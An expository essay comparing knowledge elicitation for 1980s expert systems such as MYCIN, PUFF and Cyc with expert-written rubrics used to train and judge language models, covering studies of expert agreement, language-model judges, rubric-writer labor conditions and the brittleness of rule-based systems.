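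The word "never" seems too strong. A physician who calculates a bicarbonate dose from the textbook formula can report every step, because the steps are written down. The claim is more convincing for judgments like the one about the ponds and the bacteria. If Compton and Jansen are right, tacit knowledge is also different from what Feigenbaum supposed. He thought experts had private knowledge that a patient engineer could draw out. On Compton and Jansen's account, the expert composes some of it in reply to the question, so different answers on different days needn't mean that either was a mistake.

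This is partly good news for rubrics, because experts can write a criterion without describing how they think. They only need to give a reason why an answer to one particular prompt is good or bad, which Compton and Jansen think experts can do.

But a reason someone constructs to defend a verdict may not be the reason they reached it. Suppose a lawyer dislikes a memo because it misses the client's main worry. When asked for criteria, the lawyer writes that the memo should cite the three leading cases, which is also true and much easier to put into words. Training will then reward a model for citing those cases, even if its memo misses the client's main worry too.

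### A dissent from business

Some people who built expert systems for a living found elicitation easy. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff describes the experience of Expertech, a British company founded in 1984 to supply tools for building such systems on personal computers. He argues that elicitation can be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. He is responding to the common view that it is extremely onerous, for which he cites Hoffman's 1987 article. He is also puzzled by experts' reputation for being inarticulate and easily bored, and says that a confident expert, in comfortable surroundings and with enough prompting, "will exhaust any knowledge engineer".

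In an early experiment, Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. By the end they could agree on draft rules, though these were far from complete. One larger commercial example is a Finnish bank's system for assessing loans to farmers, which has about 3,000 rules.

D'Agapeyeff's method centers on what he calls prompted prototyping. The engineer drafts some rules and the expert corrects them, because nearly everyone finds it easier to criticize rules than to create them. The engineer then runs the program on new data. When it makes a mistake, the expert says what went wrong, and the engineer immediately enters the correction and runs the program again. An unfamiliar combination of circumstances can lead an expert to state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer has never heard of.

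Experts asked a direct question often give the official answer. D'Agapeyeff describes a prototype for a bank that handled dead people's estates. The law required fewer formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and an ordinary program would have applied that limit exactly. An expert at the bank would have been more flexible, since the bank already had safeguards for estates up to £5,000 and could as well treat one of £5,200 the same way.

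The engineer's choice of expert also matters. Managers tend to propose someone eminent from head office or the research department. In coal mining, people who had worked underground took extreme care to keep dirt out of a machine's control unit, because opening the unit could mean taking the whole machine out of the mine. Someone at head office might not have realized how serious dirt in the unit was.

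D'Agapeyeff admits that his evidence is mainly anecdotal, and he had tools to sell. He claims only that the approach works for narrow tasks with willing experts, and he thinks a project is probably doomed if managers have forced the expert to take part. Making the rules complete enough to use is separate and substantial work.

Given those limits, his account contradicts Feigenbaum's less than it first seems to. PUFF was quick to build under much the same conditions. D'Agapeyeff also shares some of Compton and Jansen's doubts. His experts readily admitted that the neat logical steps they wrote down for a decision had little to do with how they had made it.

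### How Surge AI writes a rubric

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI describe a modern workflow in detail. Their dataset of complex instructions, ComplexConstraints, has a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts with a median of 19 criteria each. Surge sells such data, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that expert rubrics work.

An invented prompt illustrates the steps. A clinic manager asks for a week's schedule for six nurses in which nobody works a morning shift right after a night shift.

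An expert writes the prompt from scratch, along with a reference answer, in this case a working schedule. The rubric is based on the reference answer.

Before writing any criteria, the rubric writer reads several models' answers and restates in plain words what the user wants and why. The manager, for example, wants a schedule she can put on the wall without starting an argument. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article they are reading in Spanish. If the rubric writer skipped this step and took the request at face value, the rubric would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and training would teach the model to respond to the wording of a request and ignore its context.

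The author then writes criteria based on the restated intent and labels each one as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. "No nurse works a morning shift directly after a night shift" is explicit and objective. "The schedule is easy to read at a glance" is subjective, and it is implicit because the manager never asked for it.

Each criterion should cover the smallest unit that is still meaningful. In the bicarbonate question, if an author split "recommends about 150 mEq at first" into "gives a dose" and "states the dose in mEq", an answer recommending the dangerous 780 mEq would meet both. For factual criteria, the author includes the correct answer so that the judge doesn't have to supply it.

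Next, the author tests the criterion on the judge by grading the reference answer by hand and checking that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguous wording and revises it. Then the author edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In the nurses' schedule, the author might swap two shifts so that one nurse finishes a night shift and starts another shift that morning. A judge that passed the original schedule only because its table was tidy would also pass the edited one, and so fail the test.

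An author discovered through this loop that the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. After the author reworded the criterion, the judge's grades matched the author's on both the original answer and the edited one. The test is sensible and easy to run, but it covers only one answer and its altered version, both chosen by the author. In training, the judge will grade thousands of answers that the author never imagined.

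A second expert reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer decides when the experts disagree. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They also don't report how many hours a rubric took, so readers can't compare that time with the time spent on PUFF's rules.

### What training on the rubrics achieved

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on ComplexConstraints. On prompts held back from training, the average share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A model from the same family with roughly 60 times as many parameters, but no training on ComplexConstraints, met 73.9 percent.

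The small model matched a much larger one, but only the small one had been trained on these prompts, so its scores on other groups' tests are better evidence that it learned something general. On AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following for which Meta's researchers used different rubric writers, its score rose from 28.2 to 36.6 percent. On MultiChallenge, the test of longer conversations, its score rose by 10.1 points overall and nearly doubled, from 23.6 to 45.7 percent, on the part that checks whether the model still follows instructions given earlier.

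They also report on CoreCraft, a simulated company in which a model handles customer-support tasks with software tools. After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6, a much larger open model, solved 36.8 percent of held-out tasks, up from 25.4 percent. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use.

The training therefore seems to work, even allowing for the small model's single run. The study can't show whether it works *because experts wrote the rubrics*, since it has no control group. That would require a second model trained on the same prompts, with criteria written by amateurs or by a language model.

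The nearest comparison is with an earlier project by the AdvancedIF team, which used machine-written rubrics and gained 6.7 points on the same test, against 8.4 here. The two projects used different base models and training methods, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than controlled. They also cite other researchers' finding that human-written rubrics are considerably more accurate than machine-written ones.

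Business writing accounts for 39 percent of the training prompts and scheduling for 22 percent. The rest includes sorting data, personal planning and creative writing. These tasks require care and some office experience, but not the kind of knowledge that comes from ten years of treating infections, so the gains are weak evidence of how well a rubric can capture such knowledge.

### Which of the old methods survive

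Rubric writing, like earlier knowledge engineering, starts from specific cases. Feigenbaum, d'Agapeyeff and Compton all had experts talk about particular problems instead of general principles, and a rubric's author never has to state a general principle. D'Agapeyeff's engineers did eventually ask what a group of special rules had in common, so that the program could handle cases nobody had tried. In rubric training, the model has to generalize from the specific cases itself.

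Surge's rubric writers also read several models' answers first, so they have something to criticize before they have to create anything. A developer could take this further and have experts correct a rubric drafted by a language model, which would be close to Hoffman's structured interview. His expert reviewed more than 1,400 entries in about ten hours, changed or deleted around 30 percent of them, and enlarged the list by about 15 percent. Surge avoids machine-written rubrics because Mehta and colleagues think such rubrics tend to miss what the user wants. A hurried expert correcting one might well accept a criterion because it looks plausible.

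Surge also uses difficult cases, but they are difficult for the model. Hoffman chose cases that were difficult for the expert, which is why his two interpreters ended up arguing through their hypotheses aloud. A clinic manager may find the nurses' schedule easy even if the model doesn't get it right, and write down what she would check without having to examine her own reasoning.

Rubric writing mostly does without a knowledge engineer. In Surge's workflow, experts write the criteria and other experts review them, but nobody is assigned to ask naive questions. D'Agapeyeff found that experts left out rules they considered blindingly obvious, and that an engineer needed persistence and tact to get them. He also doubted that anyone could recall the detail of their know-how "by pecking at a typewriter", which is close to what a rubric's author does.

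The judge does replace the engineer in one respect, because its mistakes make the author think again, though about wording. Its mistake over "his heart" showed the author that a criterion was ambiguous, whereas the expert often realized that a rule was missing when d'Agapeyeff's program got a new case wrong. A rubric author could get the same benefit by scoring several answers and checking whether the ranking looks right. If a bad answer comes first, the author has to say what is wrong with it, and that may be the missing criterion.

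Surge's authors score leading models' answers as they work, so they have a chance to notice such cases, but Mehta and colleagues say the scoring is meant to set the difficulty of the prompts. The checks the paper describes compare the judge with the author on one criterion at a time. None compares the total score with the author's overall opinion of an answer, whereas PUFF's builders compared their whole program's diagnoses with their specialist's.

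Peer review has carried over from knowledge engineering to rubric writing, though Surge uses it as quality control. D'Agapeyeff's experts discussed individual rules together, and many said they understood their own work better afterwards. A senior reviewer's ruling settles a disagreement faster than discussion does, but it may leave the reason for the disagreement unwritten.

The workflow includes nothing like contrived tasks, although these did well in the old experiments. An expert could, for example, sort a dozen answers into piles before writing any criteria, then explain what separates the piles. This would take more of the expert's time, which is short in the current market.

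### Who writes the rubrics, and on what terms

AI developers often hire experts through intermediaries. The Turkish news site bianet names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. These workers write prompts, evaluate models' reasoning and grade the models' answers. Some have full-time jobs and do this in the evenings, while others have lost work or are recent graduates who can't find jobs.

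The market seems to be growing very fast. According to bianet, Mercor's gross revenue reached a yearly rate of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, and the company was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation. These figures are second-hand, and a labor broker's gross revenue normally includes what it pays its workers.

Applicants go through a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers, their pacing, their enunciation and how often they say "um". Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants. The interview may select people who speak well about their profession, which was one of the qualities d'Agapeyeff looked for. He also wanted people who knew the practical side of the job, like the miners who worried about dirt, and a low acceptance rate is no evidence that the accepted applicants have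 this knowledge.

Some rubrics apparently come from people with no experience of the job. In the opinion piece *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel complains that engineers or data contractors often research a profession online for an afternoon and then write its rubric. Such a rubric for a legal contract checks that the expected sections are there, whereas a senior lawyer would check whether the indemnification clause limits liability in a way that a court would enforce. Auriel calls this one of the most common failures in AI laboratories but gives no numbers. The old experiment with people who knew nothing about their subject suggests that a laboratory might not notice, because common sense is enough to produce something plausible.

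Real experts may not have time to use what they know. bianet interviewed a freelance communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who worked through a broker on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about the guidelines.

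This is one anonymous account, and bianet doesn't name the broker. Mehta and colleagues don't describe the pay or time limits for the people who wrote ComplexConstraints. bianet also reports that Surge faces class-action claims alleging unpaid wages and misclassification of workers.

Still, conditions like Victoria's would affect the steps in the rubric workflow that take the most thought. An author can list obvious criteria quickly, but reading several answers, restating what the user wants and editing an answer to test the judge take longer. Under a strict time limit, the author does that work unpaid or skips it. If nobody answers questions, the author also has to guess what the developer wants when a guideline is ambiguous.

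Secrecy and sudden cancellations make it harder to build up experience. Victoria's contract had confidentiality clauses, and she said that even the team leaders seemed not to know from day to day whether the project would continue. Another worker, whom bianet calls Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex, which pays experts less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for stability. He and about thirty colleagues learned by email, without warning, that the project was over. After two years, a team presumably knows which instructions people misread and which mistakes recur, and the next team has to learn these things again.

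D'Agapeyeff thought of elicitation as a bargain in which experts gave their knowledge in return for an interesting experience and a real part in the project. His engineers explained to them how the software worked and what would happen at each stage. Money can replace some of that, and many people like flexible, well-paid work. It's less clear that a worker refreshing a screen in the hope of another task will volunteer the awkward details that d'Agapeyeff's experts offered out of fascination with their own know-how.

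Unpaid overruns also give contractors a reason to let a language model write the criteria. It is unclear how often this happens, and a plausible machine-written rubric would be hard to spot. A developer that missed one would pay an expert's rate for criteria it could have generated itself, and would train on a language model's criteria while believing they were a professional's. Auriel advises requiring every rubric to come with an explanation of how its author created it, which would at least give a reviewer something to ask about.

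## How closely rubrics match expert judgment

Developers who pay specialists to write rubrics want the resulting scores to match what specialists would think of the answers. This requires specialists to agree reasonably well with one another, and the judge to apply their criteria as they meant them. Paying specialists also makes sense only if their criteria work better than those a language model could write for almost nothing. Researchers have measured all of this, and some of their results conflict.

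### Eight specialists rate MYCIN

MYCIN's builders ran into disagreement among experts when they evaluated the program. In two early studies, infectious-disease specialists approved of about 75 percent of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the Stanford book on MYCIN, explains why the team found that figure hard to interpret. The specialists knew the advice came from a computer and may have judged it more strictly than a colleague's. Nobody knew how a very good physician would have scored, and the team began to wonder whether 75 percent was close to the maximum.

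Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore mixed MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones to conceal which were MYCIN's. A physician who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case from a written summary. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had received.

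Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then wrote their own prescriptions for each case. They rated each of the other ten as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They didn't know who had written each prescription, or that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
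|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best human by only two ratings out of 80. The study used only ten cases, so it is much better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them.

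The evaluators rejected nearly half of what the five Stanford specialists prescribed, even though three of the five were qualified to serve as evaluators themselves. In one case, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice as not acceptable. Yu and colleagues think the evaluators would have agreed more on routine cases.

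Expert opinion is hard to replace even when experts disagree. A developer could avoid such disputes by checking only whether the prescribed drugs covered the organism that the laboratory eventually found. The physicians who had treated the patients had a perfect score on that test, but they had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A program rewarded only for covering the right organism would also learn to prescribe too many drugs.

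A rubric can hide this sort of disagreement. If one of the eight evaluators had written a rubric for the penicillin case, it would probably have included a criterion for that evaluator's preferred treatment. The judge would then have applied that criterion every time, and the score would not have shown that half the panel disagreed.

### Two ways to measure agreement

In studies of rubrics, experts usually judge only whether a given answer meets a given criterion. The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement here. If an expert finds that an answer meets 80 out of 100 criteria, a judge that marks every criterion as met without reading the answer will agree with the expert 80 percent of the time.

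Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately. For each verdict, precision P is the share of the judge's uses of it that the expert agrees with, and recall R is the share of the expert's uses that the judge also finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The judge that always returns "met" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 on that verdict, for an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 on "not met" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

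A judge that reads the answer might agree with the expert on 72 of the 80 criteria the expert counts as met and 12 of the 20 the expert counts as not met. Precision and recall are then both 0.9 for "met" and 0.6 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.75. Raw agreement is 84 percent, barely higher than for the judge that read nothing.

Another common statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

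$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, each grader marks 80 percent of the criteria as "met", so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the criteria. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. It is 0 for the judge that always marks "met". When two graders mark "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so studies that report one statistic can be compared with studies that report the other.

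### How far experts agree about criteria

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, asked experts whether criteria were sound and whether answers met them. They recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 questions in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria. All the legal professionals had law degrees, and those in finance needed a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience.

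One finance question asks how a bank can stay above its legal minimum of liquid assets during a market shock without selling assets in a hurry. The rubric gives 10 points for at least three numerical warning signs that should trigger action, and 7 points for at least two of six listed ways to change the timing of payments.

After a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, another independent expert marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The independent experts agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. A typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so they disagreed with about one per rubric.

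That is far more agreement than MYCIN's evaluators reached, but approving someone else's criterion is a much easier test than prescribing a treatment. A banker may approve a criterion that asks for three warning signs even if he would never have thought of it himself. D'Agapeyeff relied on this difference between approving and producing when he had experts correct draft rules instead of writing them. A fair comparison with the MYCIN study would require two experts to write rubrics for the same question independently, then compare which answers scored highest under each.

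Experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. On 101 of the tasks, two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their agreement was 0.589 by kappa and 0.813 by macro-F1. Assuming the answers met about half the criteria, the experts disagreed on roughly one criterion in five, or about three per rubric, even though the guidelines required criteria on which most readers would agree.

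HealthBench has about ten physician-written criteria per medical conversation. Akyürek and colleagues note that their macro-F1 scores are higher than HealthBench's, both between two experts and between an expert and a judge. So physicians apparently agreed even less than lawyers and finance experts about whether answers met the criteria.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports much closer agreement. Its 80 tasks, in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each require a report of several pages. Two more annotators with the same expertise regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

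Neither paper explains the difference, but revision may have contributed to it. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4 percent of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and the writers had to justify every criterion. Many criteria also concern one definite statement. For example, one criterion requires a report on a body that finances vaccines to state that breaching the body's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two careful readers are unlikely to disagree about whether the report states this.

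ProfBench also gives a rough idea of how much expert time such criteria take. Each expert spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task, including writing the question and grading three answers. At around 30 criteria per task, that comes to 20 to 40 minutes per criterion. PUFF's lung specialist spent a little under an hour per rule, but each rule could apply to many patients.

### Judges compared with a second expert

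Developers use language models as judges because experts can't grade every answer during training. If a judge agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would, using the judge seems to lose little. Judges meet that standard on one of the two benchmarks but not on the other.

| Macro-F1 against an expert's verdicts | Second expert | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
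| ProfBench | about 0.96, converted from kappa | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On PRBench, the two judges were about as good as a second expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse, at 0.77. On ProfBench, the same models were far behind a second expert. Their scores were nearly the same on both benchmarks, but the experts agreed with one another more on ProfBench.

A claim that judges are on par with experts therefore depends heavily on how consistent the experts are. On PRBench, a judge could agree with the first expert as often as the second expert does and still disagree on about a fifth of the criteria. The disagreements may also differ in kind, even when they are equally frequent. Two tired experts might make mistakes on different criteria, whereas a judge that misreads a criterion may misread it in every answer.

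The judge's reliability also varied with the subject. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall macro-F1, at 0.79. It scored 0.87 in physics and 0.83 in consulting but only 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry. The judges saw the answer and the criterion without the original question, which may have lowered their scores. Very small models were useless as judges, with one billion-parameter model scoring 0.46. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

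Averaging hides many of the errors. When Wang and colleagues used their chosen judge to score three models across the benchmark, each model's total differed from the human-graded total by 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is close enough for comparing models. In training, however, the algorithm compares individual answers to one prompt, and with only seven or thirty criteria per answer, errors are much less likely to cancel out.

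Some judges also scored answers too high. GPT-4.1 marked about five percentage points more criteria as met than the experts did, and the excess was almost equal for the three models that had written the answers. Llama 3.1 405B overcredited OpenAI's o3 by 11.5 points and DeepSeek's R1 by 6.1, which would distort a ranking of the two. GRPO compares answers within a group, so an excess that is equal for every answer mostly cancels. A bias toward a particular writing style still affects the comparison, because some answers in the group will have more of that style than others.

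### What human criteria add

The figures so far concern how people and models apply an existing rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who wrote the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference, favoring difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. A judge had to pick the answer that people preferred.

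Each judge worked under three conditions: with no rubric, with one it had generated itself, and with one written by people. For each human rubric, two annotators independently wrote drafts, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what the annotators agreed on. The annotators saw only the instruction, not the two answers.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
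| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven judges in the comparison, replacing their own rubric with a human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. More computation didn't help much, and GPT-4o-mini did no better with 32 generated rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0 percent with its own full rubric and 50 percent for random guessing.

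One instruction, written in broken English, is to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. Under the human rubric, an answer must request the missing rate. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right, so an answer that assumes 3 percent and calculates correctly scores higher than one that sensibly requests the rate.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of who applied it. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators chose the preferred answer 92 percent of the time with a human rubric and 61 percent with one written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83 and 54 percent with the same rubrics. Changing the rubric thus shifted accuracy by about 30 points, while changing who applied it shifted accuracy by 7 to 9. A score for human evaluators with no rubric would have been useful. If it were well above 61 percent, that would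 mean the generated rubrics made evaluators reject answers they would otherwise have recognized as better.

Gemini could judge a single criterion in a human rubric correctly and still choose the wrong answer. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a judge found that an answer failed a requirement for a complete, reusable piece of code, but chose it anyway because of its explanation. A formula that adds up separate verdicts would at least have lowered the answer's score for the failure.

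These results support having humans write rubrics, but they provide little evidence about the value of specialists. The nine annotators were practitioners in the relevant fields and PhD candidates, all with extensive experience in evaluating language-processing systems. The questions came from ordinary chat, programming, science and safety. People don't need years of banking experience to see that a savings calculation requires an interest rate. The human advantage there came from thinking about what the user needed, which Surge's rubric writers are supposed to do before they write any criteria.

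Part of the gap also reflects conventions about when to refuse. On the safety questions, judges with generated rubrics were right only about 25 to 30 percent of the time in most tests, and human rubrics raised this to around 90 percent. The human rubrics specified when to expect a refusal. A model that hadn't been given that policy could write sensible criteria and still fail.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human criterion. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since a criterion can be valid even if two annotators and a reviewer didn't include it. It's also hard to say how bad 54 percent is without knowing how much two people's criteria would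 overlap if they worked separately.

*RubricRAG* (2026) compares criteria written by language models with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The models captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained, clinically grounded requirements. Showing a model human rubrics for similar questions brought its criteria closer to the physicians', and training it on human rubrics brought them closer still. However, resemblance to physicians' criteria is an indirect test, and it doesn't show what happens when another model is trained on the generated criteria.

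### Training on physicians' criteria and on a model's

Gunjal and colleagues ran that training experiment. They trained the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using either the physicians' criteria or criteria from a language model. A judge then graded the model's responses to 1,000 other HealthBench conversations against physicians' criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
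|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Generated criteria, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Generated criteria, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on criteria generated by OpenAI's o3-mini with a reference answer gave slightly better results than training on physicians' criteria. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to mean much, and another run with the same kind of generated rubric scored 37.2 percent. But the comparison gives no sign that the physicians' criteria had an advantage. If they were much better for training, they should have led to clearly higher scores, especially since the test consisted of criteria from the same project and any habits that HealthBench's physicians shared would have helped.

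Reference answers added about four points. Gunjal and colleagues treat these answers as a stand-in for an expert, under the heading "Expert guidance is crucial for synthetic rubric generation". But elsewhere they say that a reference answer may come from an expert or from a stronger language model. If a model wrote the answer, the "expert guidance" would have come from a machine too. Reference answers may help simply because it's easier to say what a good answer contains when you have one in front of you.

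GPT-4o, a better model, made up part of the difference without any reference answer. The model trained with its criteria scored 34.2 percent, 0.6 points below the result with physicians' criteria. A current model might do better than GPT-4o, though no result here shows this.

Gunjal and colleagues also work at Scale AI, which sells the labor of human experts, so they had no obvious commercial reason to find that a cheap model could replace physicians. This makes the result more credible, but it comes from one small model, one field and one test.

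The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the gap was more than 22 points in RubricBench and almost zero here. RubricBench's pairs were deliberately difficult, so a judge without the one important criterion would often choose wrongly. A small model's 16 answers to a medical question may differ in much more obvious ways, so even a mediocre rubric can reward the better ones. The judge in these training runs also read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score, so it could use its own medical knowledge where the rubric was weak.

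Another difference is that RubricBench's models had only the instruction to work from, whereas the best generated rubrics in the medical experiment were based on reference answers. In the bicarbonate example, a model that read the reference answer could copy the safe dose into a criterion even if it would never have come up with that dose on its own.

### If experts don't have to write the criteria

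Published papers are another source of criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trains models to write research plans, using criteria extracted automatically from papers. This spares scientists most of the writing, because their papers already supply the material. But it works only for published knowledge, and none of PUFF's rules, for example, were in medical textbooks.

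If models can write rubrics as good as those by experts, the comparison with MYCIN becomes much weaker. The criteria would still look like a rule base, but writing them would skip the slow part of knowledge engineering, in which an expert tries to say what they know. The process would be closer to META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules from the measured spectra of known molecules, much as a model would infer criteria from good answers.

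This would also partly avoid the problem of tacit knowledge. A physician who can't explain what makes advice good may still be able to give good advice, and a model can then derive grading criteria from it. Imitating expert answers directly gave the worst score in the medical experiment, so turning answers into criteria apparently helps. But a model can extract only what is visible in the answer. If the physician considered a dangerous drug and rejected it without saying so, the criteria won't mention the drug either.

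Experts may still be needed to write tests, even where developers stop paying them to write training rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues could find out that generated criteria worked as well as physicians' only because physicians had written the test. If a language model had written both the training rubrics and the test, a high score might have meant only that one model had learned to meet another model's criteria. Writing only the test is also less work for experts, because a test of a thousand conversations needs far fewer criteria than a training set of 20,000 prompts, and developers can reuse it for the next model.

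## What rubrics leave out

Every rubric is incomplete, even when an expert writes it, and anything it omits does not affect the reward. Rule bases had the same limit. When a case fell outside its rules, an expert system often answered anyway, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Confident answers outside the rules

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to detect their own limitations. In his example, if a physician reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhea the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

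This could happen even if every rule was correct. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so it could not compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left. A bacterium missing from its vocabulary was less dangerous, because MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" and the physician knew to look elsewhere. The cholera case, however, matched enough of MYCIN's vocabulary to get a confident answer.

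McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some approved, provided someone kept it current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its abilities. McCarthy was less worried than the second group, and he suspected programmers of assuming that their users are idiots. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had common sense, and a physician would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhea needed treatment.

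In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues repeat a story they suspect is apocryphal. An expert system concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because nobody had entered the fact that only women become pregnant.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

One response was to give programs the common sense they lacked. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) starts from the observation that when something surprises people and their specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge. This includes the facts in an encyclopedia and the things an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also use analogies. A doctor who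 is out of ideas might think of the disease as an invading army and try to contain it.

The team planned to build a knowledge base of this kind over about a decade, so that narrow expert systems could fall back on it. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from the project, gives examples of the knowledge involved: water makes things wet, wet metal may rust, and inanimate objects don't get diseases.

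Even simple facts were hard to write down precisely. Lenat and colleagues give the example that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings could be small next to a meter stick, small for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe's body. They distinguish six such meanings, each with its own representation in Cyc. The intended meaning was that grebes have small wings for their body size, compared with other water birds. Most readers would understand this without noticing that they had chosen among meanings.

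Lenat (1995) explains that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, it was supposed to collect more through language understanding and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. He and Shepherd started the project "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". Development continued for decades, but Cyc never became the common foundation for expert systems that its builders had planned.

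Language models have since acquired much of this general knowledge from text. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of cholera is unlikely to recommend an antibiotic without fluids. But models still miss some obvious inferences. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI mention a support ticket in which a customer wrote that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. GPT-5 failed to infer that it was too late to cancel and that the customer needed a return.

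A gap in a rubric usually has milder effects than a gap in MYCIN's rules. If a physician forgets to write a criterion about fluids, the model's knowledge of fluids remains. But the reward no longer encourages mentioning them, and an answer that leaves them out can score as well as one that puts them first.

### Making a system notice unfamiliar cases

Compton and colleagues tried to make a program detect when a case was beyond its competence, a property they called prudence. They used Compton's ripple-down rules, in which each case follows a path of rules to a conclusion. For every path, the program records the values that earlier cases had for each item of data, or the range if the item is a number. If a new case has a value outside the record, the program flags the conclusion for an expert to check. For example, if every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" was a woman, the first man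 on that path would trigger a warning, even though nobody had written a rule about men.

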